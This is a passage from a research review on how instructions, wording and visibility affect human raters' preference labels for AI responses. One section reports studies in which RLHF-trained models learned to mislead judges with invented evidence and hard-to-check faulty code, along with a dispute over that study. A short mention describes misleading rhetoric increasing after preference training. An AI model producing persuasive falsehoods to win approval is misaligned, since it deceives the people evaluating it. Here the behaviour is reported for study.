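| Question only | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly |
| Question only, with tunnels | Best expected result | 10 / 10 | Not significantly |
| Question only, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly |

The small groups make the later results less certain than the p-values suggest. Ten people judging 50 pairs apiece produce up to 500 judgments, and the tests compare individual judgments. But if the correlation between one person's judgments were only 0.05, those 500 would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. Real effects can also go undetected in small groups, so the weak results for question wording don't show that wording is unimportant.

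In the training and question experiments, the researchers also replaced participants who failed attention or comprehension checks. The results therefore describe people who understood the task and were paying attention, and a company can't assume that of its own raters.

Following a rule more closely did not always produce better training data, either. People trained in partial return followed that rule well, but a program that learned from their choices performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a technical difficulty in working out the game's points from that kind of choice. Choices from people trained in regret did improve the program's performance.

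A more basic difference is that participants in the game knew exactly what a coin was worth, whereas an honesty-first instruction gives raters no exact values to compare. A rater has to decide whether an otherwise excellent response with a small exaggeration is better than a candid but thin one. These experiments support the claim that people can learn and apply a rule for choosing between two options, but they don't show whether people would apply a rule about honesty when the dishonest response is more appealing.

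### Knowing that a choice trains an AI

People may also change their choices without being given a rule, because they know what the choices are for. Treiman and colleagues studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but many people turn down offers they consider unfair.

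In the first experiment, participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and reminded them every round. A control group of 103 heard nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less (p = 0.01), while the two groups treated fair offers about the same.

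Those participants might have been trying to earn more in the later session, so for a second experiment the researchers added a group of 107 people whose choices would train an AI that only others would meet. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001), at about the same rate as people who expected to meet the AI themselves. Rejecting a $3 offer cost them only 15 cents at most, but they did it for the benefit of strangers.

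*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, a 2024 follow-up by the same team (Treiman, Ho and Kool), reports five experiments with the same basic result. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from WashU, the researchers' university. The researchers also invited participants back and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept rejecting more unfair offers.

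The results suggest that people who know they are training an AI may choose what they think it should learn over what they would like for themselves. However, these choices were about fairness rather than honesty, and none was a preference label. If the effect carries over to rating AI responses, a rater might mark down a flattering falsehood that they would have enjoyed as a user. Raters might also teach values that the developer never asked for. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants what the AI should learn, and people have different ideas of what is fair.

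The findings also affect how researchers should test an honesty-first instruction. Both groups need the same information about how the company will use their labels. If only the honesty-first group heard that its choices would train an AI, that knowledge could cause a difference that looked like an effect of the instruction. Because the changed behaviour persisted, it's also risky to have the same people judge first under the honesty-first instruction and then under neutral wording. They may keep following the first instruction, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

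### Guidelines for real AI responses

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared three ways of having people label AI responses, with the aim of improving a reward model. In the simplest, annotators saw only the conversation and two responses. In the second, they also saw annotation guidelines and AI-generated notes on the task, such as how objective or controversial it was and which qualities a good response should have. In the third, they could also use search engines and leading AI models.

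Labels from the simplest method raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. With the guidelines and notes, the gain was 1.1 points, and with the full method it was 3.2.

Better guidance may therefore have improved the labels, but the guidelines and notes were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. The same annotators also worked under all three methods, on different sets of pairs, and could have carried habits from one to another. The outcome was the reward model's score, which doesn't measure how many choices changed or whether candid responses won more often. The largest improvement came with the search tools and AI models, which fits the earlier evidence that raters often cannot check which response is right.

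### Raters' own explanations

An easier way to check whether raters follow an instruction is to ask them to explain their choices. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, three to five annotators usually judged each pair and wrote a short justification. The guidelines told them to consider four qualities in order: following the user's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Under correctness, annotators were to prefer responses that challenged a false premise or expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. They were also told to search the internet when unsure. So the guidelines included some rules about candour but did not put honesty first.

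Wang and colleagues had an AI model classify 6,618 justifications, one for each pair, by the features they mentioned. These were the same kinds of features that Sharma and colleagues had used to study flattery. Only 5.9% of justifications mentioned a stylistic factor such as friendliness, humour or persuasiveness, 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user or matching the user's style, and 0.3% mentioned how authoritative or assertive a response was. Wang and colleagues took these low figures as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked.

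The 5.9% figure for "stylistic" reasons counts tone but leaves out much of what makes a response look polished. The classifier found that 38.0% of justifications discussed how well written a response was and 13.5% discussed its structure, but Wang and colleagues grouped those with helpfulness and coherence. The guidelines allowed such reasons, telling annotators to prefer better formatting when the user had not asked for a particular format, and one sample justification praised a response's style and formatting.

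There was also no group working under different guidelines, so the figure might have been just as low without the guidance. Sharma and colleagues did find that tone and agreement predicted choices, but they inferred this from the choices themselves, using different responses and raters. Comparing their results with the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference therefore means comparing raters' choices with written explanations.

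Raters' stated reasons can't establish why they chose a response, because people don't always notice what influences them. A rater may find a confident response more believable and sincerely write that it was "more accurate". The classifier would then record a reason about truth, even though the confident tone led to the choice. Raters also know which reasons their employer wants. Someone who has just read that correctness outranks formatting has an incentive to mention correctness, even if they chose the response for another reason.

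Annotators' written reasons could miss a bias caused by the order of the responses. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that people favoured the response they had read most recently. If recency did play a part, annotators probably didn't give it as a reason, and the classifier had no category for it. Swapping the order at random would reveal such a bias in their choices, whatever reasons they wrote.

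## When do confident and polished responses still win?

Confident and polished responses tend to win when raters don't notice their faults, and telling raters to check isn't enough. In the clearest experiment, raters instructed to look up facts marked factual errors in about 2% of confidently worded responses, while the researchers found errors in about 25%. An honesty-first instruction is more likely to work when the fault is easy to see.

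### Errors behind confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked whether a response's tone affects how many mistakes people find in it. The paper was published in 2024, and its models are now several generations old. They gave five language models three kinds of task: summarising a news article, describing a product and explaining how to do something. Before some requests, they added one of four prompts. These told the model to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if it didn't know the topic, to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, or to use complex language. Raters saw the request and the responses but never these prompts.

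Three separate groups of crowdworkers judged the resulting 1,500 responses. The first scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The second marked each error on a list as present or absent, and were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts. The third scored how assertive and how complex each response was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers' scores and error marks are closely related to preference labels because they are also human judgments of AI responses.

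| Hidden prompt | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowdworkers | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

(These figures leave out responses that refused the request.)

As the wording became more confident, crowdworkers marked fewer errors, although the researchers found more. The last two columns are more troubling. A response misrepresents the request if, for example, its summary changes a fact in the article. Crowdworkers can catch that without looking anything up, because the article is on the screen. They missed most of these errors too, so lack of access to the facts can't be the whole explanation. Some probably didn't compare the texts closely, and a confident tone gave them less reason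 to.

Complex language, another kind of polish, did not hide mistakes in this way. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones, a negligible difference.

The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. They had written the hidden prompts and knew what they expected to find, and a confident tone is easy to recognise. The samples were also small. The 300 responses were spread over five kinds of prompt, or about 60 for each, and the published percentages are consistent with 14 factual errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones. A difference of that size could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that confident responses contained more errors. It gives much stronger evidence that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in confident responses, because the true error rate is unlikely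 to be below 15%, far above the 2.2% that crowdworkers found.

Raters also liked assertive responses better. The correlation between one group's assertiveness scores and another group's quality scores was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Since different people gave the two scores, one person's general enthusiasm for a response can't explain the link. But Hosking and colleagues point out that confident wording may make a response seem better, or a good response may seem more confident.

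Two further reasons count against reading the 0.68 correlation as a dislike of candour. The cautious prompt made models refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and the paper reports removing refusals from the error rates but not from this correlation. The prompt also told the models to act as if they were ignorant, so the cautious responses weren't candid. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead, though it had given a recipe without the hidden prompt. A rater who marks down that reply is penalising a false admission of ignorance and a useless answer. Matched pairs would avoid both problems.

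Encouragingly, a response can score well without sounding confident. At the same quality score, responses from Command 52B were less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B.

### Noticing an error and penalising it

Even when raters notice an error, they may not care much about it. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues used the errors marked by one group of raters to predict the quality scores given by another. This let them estimate the expected drop in score when each type of error was present. The drop was largest for refusing a reasonable request and much smaller for factual errors and misrepresentations.

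Part of the low weight on truthfulness may come from errors that raters missed, rather than from caring more about getting an answer than about getting a true one. The people who gave the quality scores weren't told to check facts, and an error they didn't notice couldn't lower the score, whereas a refusal was obvious.

The second group also gave each response an overall score after completing the error list. In almost every case, their scores were more closely correlated with the errors than were the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that the list brought those errors to mind and so influenced the overall score. An honesty-first instruction might work the same way.

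The evidence for priming is weaker than it looks because the raters who used the list supplied both the error marks and the overall scores. If one of them wrongly believes that a correct date is false, that rater marks an error and also lowers the score, so the marks and scores agree more closely even if the list had no influence. A better test would compare both groups' scores with error marks from other people.

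The list may have changed which model came first. Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by an average score of 3.79 to 3.76 without it, but trailed by 3.66 to 3.77 with it. These margins are tiny. Factual errors are unlikely to explain the switch, because crowdworkers had marked them in more of MPT's responses (5.6% against 4.2%). Falcon's responses strayed off topic more often, which is easier to spot than a factual error.

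Giving raters a list of errors to check doesn't stop their general impression of a response from affecting how they mark each error, either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than the others, yet raters marked them as less factual. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then find errors to match. If so, a polished response would benefit from the same habit.

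All this suggests a simple way to think about an instruction's effect. Take pairs in which the polished response contains an error and the candid one does not. Let d be the chance that a rater notices the error, w the chance that a rater who has noticed it chooses the candid response, and g the chance that a rater who hasn't noticed it chooses the candid response anyway. Then:

share of pairs the candid response wins = d × w + (1 − d) × g

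Suppose, with invented numbers, that g is 30% and that an honesty-first instruction raises w from 50% to 100%, which is perfect compliance:

| | Raters notice 10% of errors | Raters notice 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 32% | 42% |
| Honesty-first instruction | 37% | 72% |
| Effect of the instruction | 5 points | 30 points |

The effect is d multiplied by the change in w. When raters notice only one error in ten, even perfect compliance adds just 5 points, so a company might wrongly conclude that its raters had ignored the rule. The calculation assumes that the instruction changes only w, but it might also make raters check more carefully, which would raise d, or make them favour cautious wording in general, which would raise g.

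### Models that became more convincing

Errors that raters miss can become more common during training because nothing penalizes them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is training a model on human judgments, typically through a reward model. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about a long story and to write programs, and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

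Wen and colleagues hired experienced judges. The 35 who judged answers to story questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten who judged programs were students who knew the programming language well. They had three minutes per question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run and test. They only had to decide whether each answer was correct, and they earned more when they were right ($3 rather than $1.50 per question). This gave them a stronger incentive to find the truth than a written instruction alone would, but their verdicts on single answers are not preference labels.

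| Task | What the training rewarded | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Reward model built from judgments of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

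Approval rose while correctness barely changed. The judges made at least as much effort as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs. But the wrong answers had become harder to catch. On story questions, the trained model's answers included more believable invented evidence and more consistent arguments for its choice. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a judge wrote, while untrained models' faulty programs typically failed the first.

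In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that ordinary training caused this. They reproduced the original training result, without the human judges, and then found problems in the code. The reward model was never given the story that the questions were about. The model being trained was given only the opening, cut so short that 86–88% of cases no longer contained enough information to answer, according to a check by GPT-4o. If a model can't work out the answer and its score doesn't depend on the story, it can improve its score only by sounding right.

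Chandna and colleagues then retrained on the story questions, using only the reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. This time they gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and revised the prompts. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but they did not rerun the programming training.

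In a longer online version of the critique, Wen's team replies that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate and imitated real judges, who can't check a long text in limited time. They add that cutting text short is common outside the richest laboratories, and that they never prompted or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive people. The critics answer that Wen's team mentioned none of these choices in the paper and called the method standard. The critics' argument is stronger, because a reader of the original paper would not guess that the reward model was scoring answers about a story it had never received.

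However, the dispute leaves the human result largely intact. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and their objection concerns how the models came to write persuasive falsehoods. People who were paid to be right still accepted about two-thirds of those falsehoods on story questions. It is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such answers. The critics accept that the risk is real but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

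A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), reports a similar pattern after preference training. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements became more common in a marketplace test. The paper did not test whether careful raters could have caught these problems.

### Confident wording in other languages

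Most of these experiments were in English, but companies also hire raters who work in other languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether the same people respond differently to confidence in different languages. They recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. After each question, participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

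People relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues connect this with earlier research on Japanese, a language in which phrases like "I think" are routine and so express less doubt.

They then estimated how often someone would rely on a confident wrong answer by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the reliance figures come from geography trivia and the error rates from a broad multiple-choice exam. Each language also had only five strongly worded phrases, so one unusual phrase could move its average.

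These participants chose whether to rely on an answer without having one to inspect, which is a different task from choosing the better of two responses. Still, the results give reason not to translate an honesty-first instruction word for word. A rule about unwarranted hedges needs examples in each language, because a phrase that signals real doubt in English may only be polite in Japanese.

### Newer evidence on tone and citations

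Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with hidden prompts on current models, but studies from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of the question. They suggest that raters have some reason to consider tone when judging answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so a rater who knows nothing else will do better by choosing the unhedged answer. But tone is a poor way to catch errors, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

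Citations are a newer kind of polish that can make a response look well researched even when they don't support it. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed people's votes between responses from AI systems that search the web. The voters hadn't been told to put honesty first. They favoured responses with more citations, though most presumably never opened the links. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29 in predicting the winner, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

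Other raters were more discerning. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, voters preferred relevant citations that supported the text they were attached to. Length also swayed them less, with a weight of 0.14 compared with 0.33 in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers favoured a wider variety of citations but fewer in total. They also marked a response down when the citations in its text didn't match its reference list, which a reader can see without leaving the page. We can't say whether the voters, the subject or the set-up caused the difference, because none of these studies assigned people to different instructions.

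Asking people to focus on credibility doesn't guarantee better choices. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared two responses from systems that look up documents before answering, and picked the one they considered more trustworthy. Many chose the objectively worse response when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

### Which of these failures could an instruction repair?

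An instruction is most likely to help when a rater notices the fault but chooses the polished response anyway. For example, a rater may see that a report hides a failed test and still prefer it for its neat layout. With a clear rule, the rater knows which consideration should come first. Raters who mark a response down just because it hedges can also learn from an instruction that justified doubt is not a defect.

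A rule to ignore tone is harder to follow well. Tone is a weak clue, but raters who have no other clue can only guess without it. The rule makes sense mainly when raters have better evidence, such as a test log or a source.

An instruction can do little about errors that raters don't notice. The crowdworkers in Hosking's experiment had already been asked to look facts up. Making the search easier may not be enough either. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with different kinds of AI help. Raters given only search results did no better or worse than those without help, possibly because they ignored the results. Raters who saw the AI's verdict with its evidence and reasoning were about 85% accurate when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The Skywork annotators who did better with search engines also had help from leading AI models.

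The kind of explanation people see seems to matter. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. People accepted more answers when they were shown the AI's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The share that were wrong was lowest when people saw points both for and against an answer.

Direct evidence can work better still. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's usual message accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its correct ones, so they could not tell the two apart. When people could also see the board, they accepted only 30% of wrong moves, though they also accepted fewer correct ones (65%). They still rated the AI as sounding almost exactly as confident, but its tone no longer determined which moves they accepted.

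Showing the failed test beside the two date-function reports would likewise give an honesty-first instruction a visible fault to act on.

Raters cannot be relied on to catch their own lapses afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and they didn't notice 91% of the swaps. If someone can accept the opposite of their own choice, a final question such as "Are you sure you chose the more honest response?" is unlikely to catch many mistakes.

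## How clear and visible must the instruction be?

An honesty-first instruction probably has to name something raters can check and appear where they will see it as they choose. In one experiment, specific criteria raised the accuracy of image labels from about 75% to 86%. In another, only about a quarter of workers followed an instruction placed in the second paragraph of a page. Neither experiment involved honesty or preference labels, so we can't tell from them how much better wording or placement would help an honesty-first instruction.

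### Standards and rules

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard because somebody still has to decide what counts as excessive.

An instruction can be a standard, such as "Prefer the more honest response," or a rule, such as "If one report omits a failed test, choose the other." A rater applying the standard to the two reports on the date function has to decide whether leaving out the leap-year test is dishonest or merely brief. A rater applying the rule only has to check whether each report mentions the test.

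A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone must first find out how reports mislead people. It can also go wrong in cases its author didn't foresee. If both reports mention the failed test, but one falsely claims that the test was already failing before the agent touched the code, the rule doesn't settle which report is better, though the standard does. If one report omits a trivial failure while the other lists every failure but invents a security check, a rater who follows the rule will pick the worse report.

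A company can use both standards and rules. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) gives the example of Facebook, whose public Community Standards leave moderators to judge whether an image glorifies violence, while its unpublished Implementation Standards tell them exactly how to handle graphic images. The sample honesty instruction at the start of this report also mixes the two. "Choose the report that accurately states what the agent did" is a standard, and "Count a concealed failure as a false statement" is closer to a rule.

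### A test with building entrances

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen tested the difference on 307 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. About a quarter had done annotation work before. Each person saw the same 100 photographs of building entrances in random order and marked whether each entrance was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three instructions, which stayed on screen beside every photograph.

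| Instruction | What counts as barrier-free | Correct labels | Said it "helped a lot" | Images that gave trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A wheelchair user can get in without another person's help | 74.9% | 43% | 18 |
| Incomplete rules | No steps, except a small doorstep or curb if technically necessary; ramps are safe and easy to use | 76.8% | 40% | 16 |
| Full rules | No steps, except a doorstep or curb of up to 2 cm; ramps are safe, easy to use and have a handrail | 85.6% | 56% | 14 |

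Full rules beat the standard by 10.7 percentage points, which Laux and colleagues express as a 14% improvement. The incomplete rules gained only 1.9 points. Their terms "small" and "easy to use" leave nearly as much to the annotator's judgment as the standard does. An honesty rule that tells raters to penalise "significant omissions" may have the same weakness.

The full rules made people more accurate, not just stricter. On entrances with a barrier, accuracy rose from 60% under the standard to 76% under the rules. On barrier-free entrances, the overall averages imply a rise from about 90% to 95%. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly 1.5 to 2.4, while the bias towards answering "barrier-free" hardly changed. An honesty-first instruction should ideally produce the same pattern.

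However, the scoring favoured the people with full rules, because one of the researchers had labelled the photographs in advance using those same rules. Someone working under the standard might reasonably decide that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, and be marked wrong. Part of the 10.7 points therefore reflects knowledge of the researchers' definition rather than better judgement about access.

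Laux and colleagues reply that people who had the full rules still made errors, that annotators shouldn't each have their own idea of accessibility, and that the rules came from German building guidance. The second point also applies to honesty rules. A company that wants all its raters to treat a concealed failure as a false statement has good reason to measure them against that definition. But it should describe the result as agreement with its definition, and check separately whether the definition is good.

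### The bonus and the extra time

Everyone received £4.50, and half of the participants in each group could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. Accuracy averaged 80.1% among those offered the bonus and 78.2% among the rest. Laux and colleagues describe this as a 3% increase, though the averages are about 2 percentage points apart. People who had the full rules and were offered the bonus did best, at 86.7%.

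The bonus made a statistically significant difference among people with full rules but not in the other two groups. This doesn't establish that the bonus worked better with rules, though it makes sense that money would help most when people know what to look for. Nobody working under the standard could have known that a missing handrail would cost them the bonus.

Annotators took 15% longer under the full rules than under the standard, averaging 2.95 seconds per image instead of 2.56. The incomplete rules took about as long as the full ones but improved accuracy very little. The bonus slowed people down more, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds, and those with both the full rules and the bonus took 3.4 seconds. In this experiment, better rules improved accuracy more than the bonus did and added less time. Laux and colleagues did not count the cost of writing the rules, but a company pays that only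 once.

### From photographs to texts

These results come from image annotation, so applying them to preference labels is a large extrapolation. Annotators can check for a handrail by looking at the photograph, but raters can't apply the rule about omitted tests without the test log. Reading the log will also add much more than 0.4 seconds.

The participants also had no reason to want the wrong answer, such as marking a photograph of steps as barrier-free. The experiment therefore tested whether people could understand and apply an instruction, but not whether they would follow it when they preferred the other option. When a false report is more satisfying to read, getting people to follow the instruction is the harder problem.

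Finally, each photograph needed one label, whereas a preference label often involves a trade-off. A response can be slightly less honest and much more useful, and a rule about one feature doesn't specify how to weigh the two. Laux and colleagues recommend rules mainly for frequent, similar tasks. They note that a standard lets experts use their knowledge, which would matter when an experienced programmer spots a kind of deception the rules don't cover.

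### Adding text or adding examples

Making instructions longer may not be enough to improve labels. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022) compared instructions with different amounts of information, using 14,040 images labelled by 156 annotators from four professional companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Adding example images improved the labels significantly, but extending the written description did not.

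This seems to conflict with the entrance experiment, where the better instruction was also longer. The full rules probably worked better because they added a test people could apply, such as looking for a handrail. Extra description that doesn't settle the hard cases gives annotators more to read without making the decision easier.

The choice of examples matters too. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) tested this with crowd workers on six labelling tasks. Workers who saw examples in the guidelines were almost always more accurate than those who saw none. Ambiguous examples helped more than randomly chosen ones, presumably because they show where the boundary between labels lies. Workers who saw only a short name for each type of difficult case sometimes did better than those who also saw an example image, possibly because the image represented its type poorly.

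Obvious examples of dishonesty are the least useful, because most raters already know that "all tests pass" is false when one has failed. They may need to see subtler cases, such as a report that says "the main tests pass" and leaves the reader to assume the rest do, or one that admits a failure in its last line after three paragraphs of success. Showing a justified hedge beside an unjustified one would also help, since raters may otherwise treat both as honest. The benefit of such examples is plausible but untested, because neither of these two studies had raters judge texts of this kind.

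### What raters do when principles conflict

Even with good examples, in some comparisons honesty will conflict with something else the company wants. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how much freedom raters have in such cases. It borrows the idea of discretion from law, where judges must often decide how general principles apply to a particular case.

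They had GPT-4o decide which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", or whether neither did. This sorts the pairs into three groups. In some, every principle that favours a response favours the same one. In others, at least two principles favour different responses. In the rest, no principle favours either response.

When principles conflict, the rater's choice shows which one won. Buyl and colleagues call the winning rate "principle supremacy". For honesty and helpfulness, it would be:

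supremacy of honesty over helpfulness = pairs where the rater sided with honesty ÷ pairs where the two principles favoured different responses

Ties are left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two principles disagree on 40 of 200 pairs and raters choose the more honest response in 26 of them. Honesty then has a supremacy of 65% over helpfulness, and helpfulness has a supremacy of 35% over honesty. A principle with a supremacy of 100% over every other is called "absolute".

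Buyl and colleagues applied the measure to real preference labels from two public datasets: the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset from Peking University. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, human raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle always prevailed. They gave the lowest priority to helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

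The raters also often chose one response when every principle that distinguished between the two favored the other. In HH-RLHF, they did so in 28.9% of the pairs in which at least one principle favored a response and no two principles disagreed. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14.4% for general preferences, 20.0% when raters were asked which response was more helpful, and 14.0% when they were asked which was safer. Buyl and colleagues call such choices "arbitrary".

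The raters had never seen the 21 principles, so they can't have disobeyed them, and they may have had good reasons for their choices that weren't on the list. GPT-4o, which judged which response each principle favored, may also have misjudged some pairs. When Buyl and colleagues asked AI models which response was better, DeepSeek-V3 went against the principles in 15.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%, compared with under 1% for GPT-4o itself. The figures still show that raters' choices can't be predicted from a list of sensible principles, even where the principles agree.

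Of the 21 principles, the closest to "be honest" is that an AI should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asked whether people were still trying to convict Donald Trump of inciting a riot. One response called the question too broad to answer, and the other stated that the Justice Department was suing him. The confidence principle favoured the first response and obedience favoured the second. The rater chose the first, though one example can't show which principle usually wins.

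The measure itself would be useful for testing an honesty-first instruction. A company could calculate the supremacy of honesty over helpfulness under the new instruction and under a neutral one, then subtract the second figure from the first. It would need pairs of responses in which honesty and helpfulness conflict, such as a thin but accurate biography and a full one with an invented date. Matched pairs aren't designed for this, because their two responses are meant to be equally useful apart from their honesty.

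### Whatever comes to mind

Raters with discretion may use it inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that people often form preferences on the spot, searched PRISM for cases where the same person rated an identical response to an identical prompt more than once. They found 44 in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

In one case, a user asked whether the musician Kanye West was a good role model, and the AI declined to take a side. One rater scored that response 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second because a different consideration was prominent each time. They attribute 14 of the 44 cases to this kind of shift. In another 25, they thought the rater had no real preference, as when someone scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

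These explanations are the researchers' interpretations, since nobody asked the raters what they were thinking. The 44 cases also can't show how common such shifts are, because the researchers picked them for their inconsistency. A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of scale, though its annotators rated how harmful users' requests were rather than judging responses. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

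The Kanye West example shows how an honesty rule can be too vague. A neutral answer can be an honest admission that a question has no settled answer, or a way of avoiding the question. A rater told only to "prefer honesty" could defend either score.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing abstract terms with concrete criteria and examples, and having raters score qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately. If raters must give a single overall judgment, the guidelines should say how to weigh these qualities, for instance "prioritize accuracy over fluency". They also suggest letting raters answer "unsure". This advice is sensible, but they did not test whether it changes raters' choices. Stating a priority may not be enough on its own, because changing only the question had weak and inconsistent effects in the driving-game experiments.

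### Do raters read the instruction?

Even a carefully worded rule has no effect on raters who don't read it. In *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, Rothwell, Carter and colleagues (2015) measured how many people skip instructions. They posted what looked like a ten-question geography quiz on a crowdsourcing site. In the instructions, they explained that the quiz was fake and gave a secret answer to enter for every question. Anyone who entered it throughout had evidently read the instructions.

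The first version put the secret answer in the second paragraph of ordinary-looking instructions. The second opened with a conspicuous warning that workers would fail if they didn't read on. The third gave the answer in the job title. Each version went to two crowds, one "vetted" and one "unvetted". Vetted workers had answered at least 100 test questions in earlier jobs with at least 70% accuracy. The unvetted crowd consisted mostly of workers who were new or had poor records.

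| Where the instruction appeared | Unvetted workers who followed it | Vetted workers who followed it | What would remain of a 30-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paragraph | 25% of 509 | 27% of 297 | 8 points |
| After a conspicuous warning | 47% of 339 | 41% of 292 | 13 points |
| Job title | 57% of 328 | 80% of 143 | 19 points |

The last column is an illustration based on the assumptions that an honesty-first instruction would raise candid wins by 30 points if every rater read it, and that raters who don't read it choose as they would under a neutral instruction. The effect is then 30 points multiplied by the share of raters who read the instruction, with the two crowds combined.

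A worker's good record made no detectable difference until the answer was in the title. Rothwell and colleagues suggest that experienced workers feel confident enough to start without reading. Workers who failed didn't appear to go back to the instructions either, even after being told that the answers were there. About 1% disputed their result, and none of their comments suggested that they had looked again.

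The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to people who label AI responses today, because these were anonymous workers doing a short job more than a decade ago, and some of the unvetted ones may have been automated programs. A company can also train and supervise its own raters. The three versions ran at different times and differed in wording and prominence, so visibility may not explain the whole rise. But the gap between the first and third versions is far too large to be chance, and it is risky to assume that raters have absorbed a rule just because it is in their guidelines.

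### Reminders and comprehension checks

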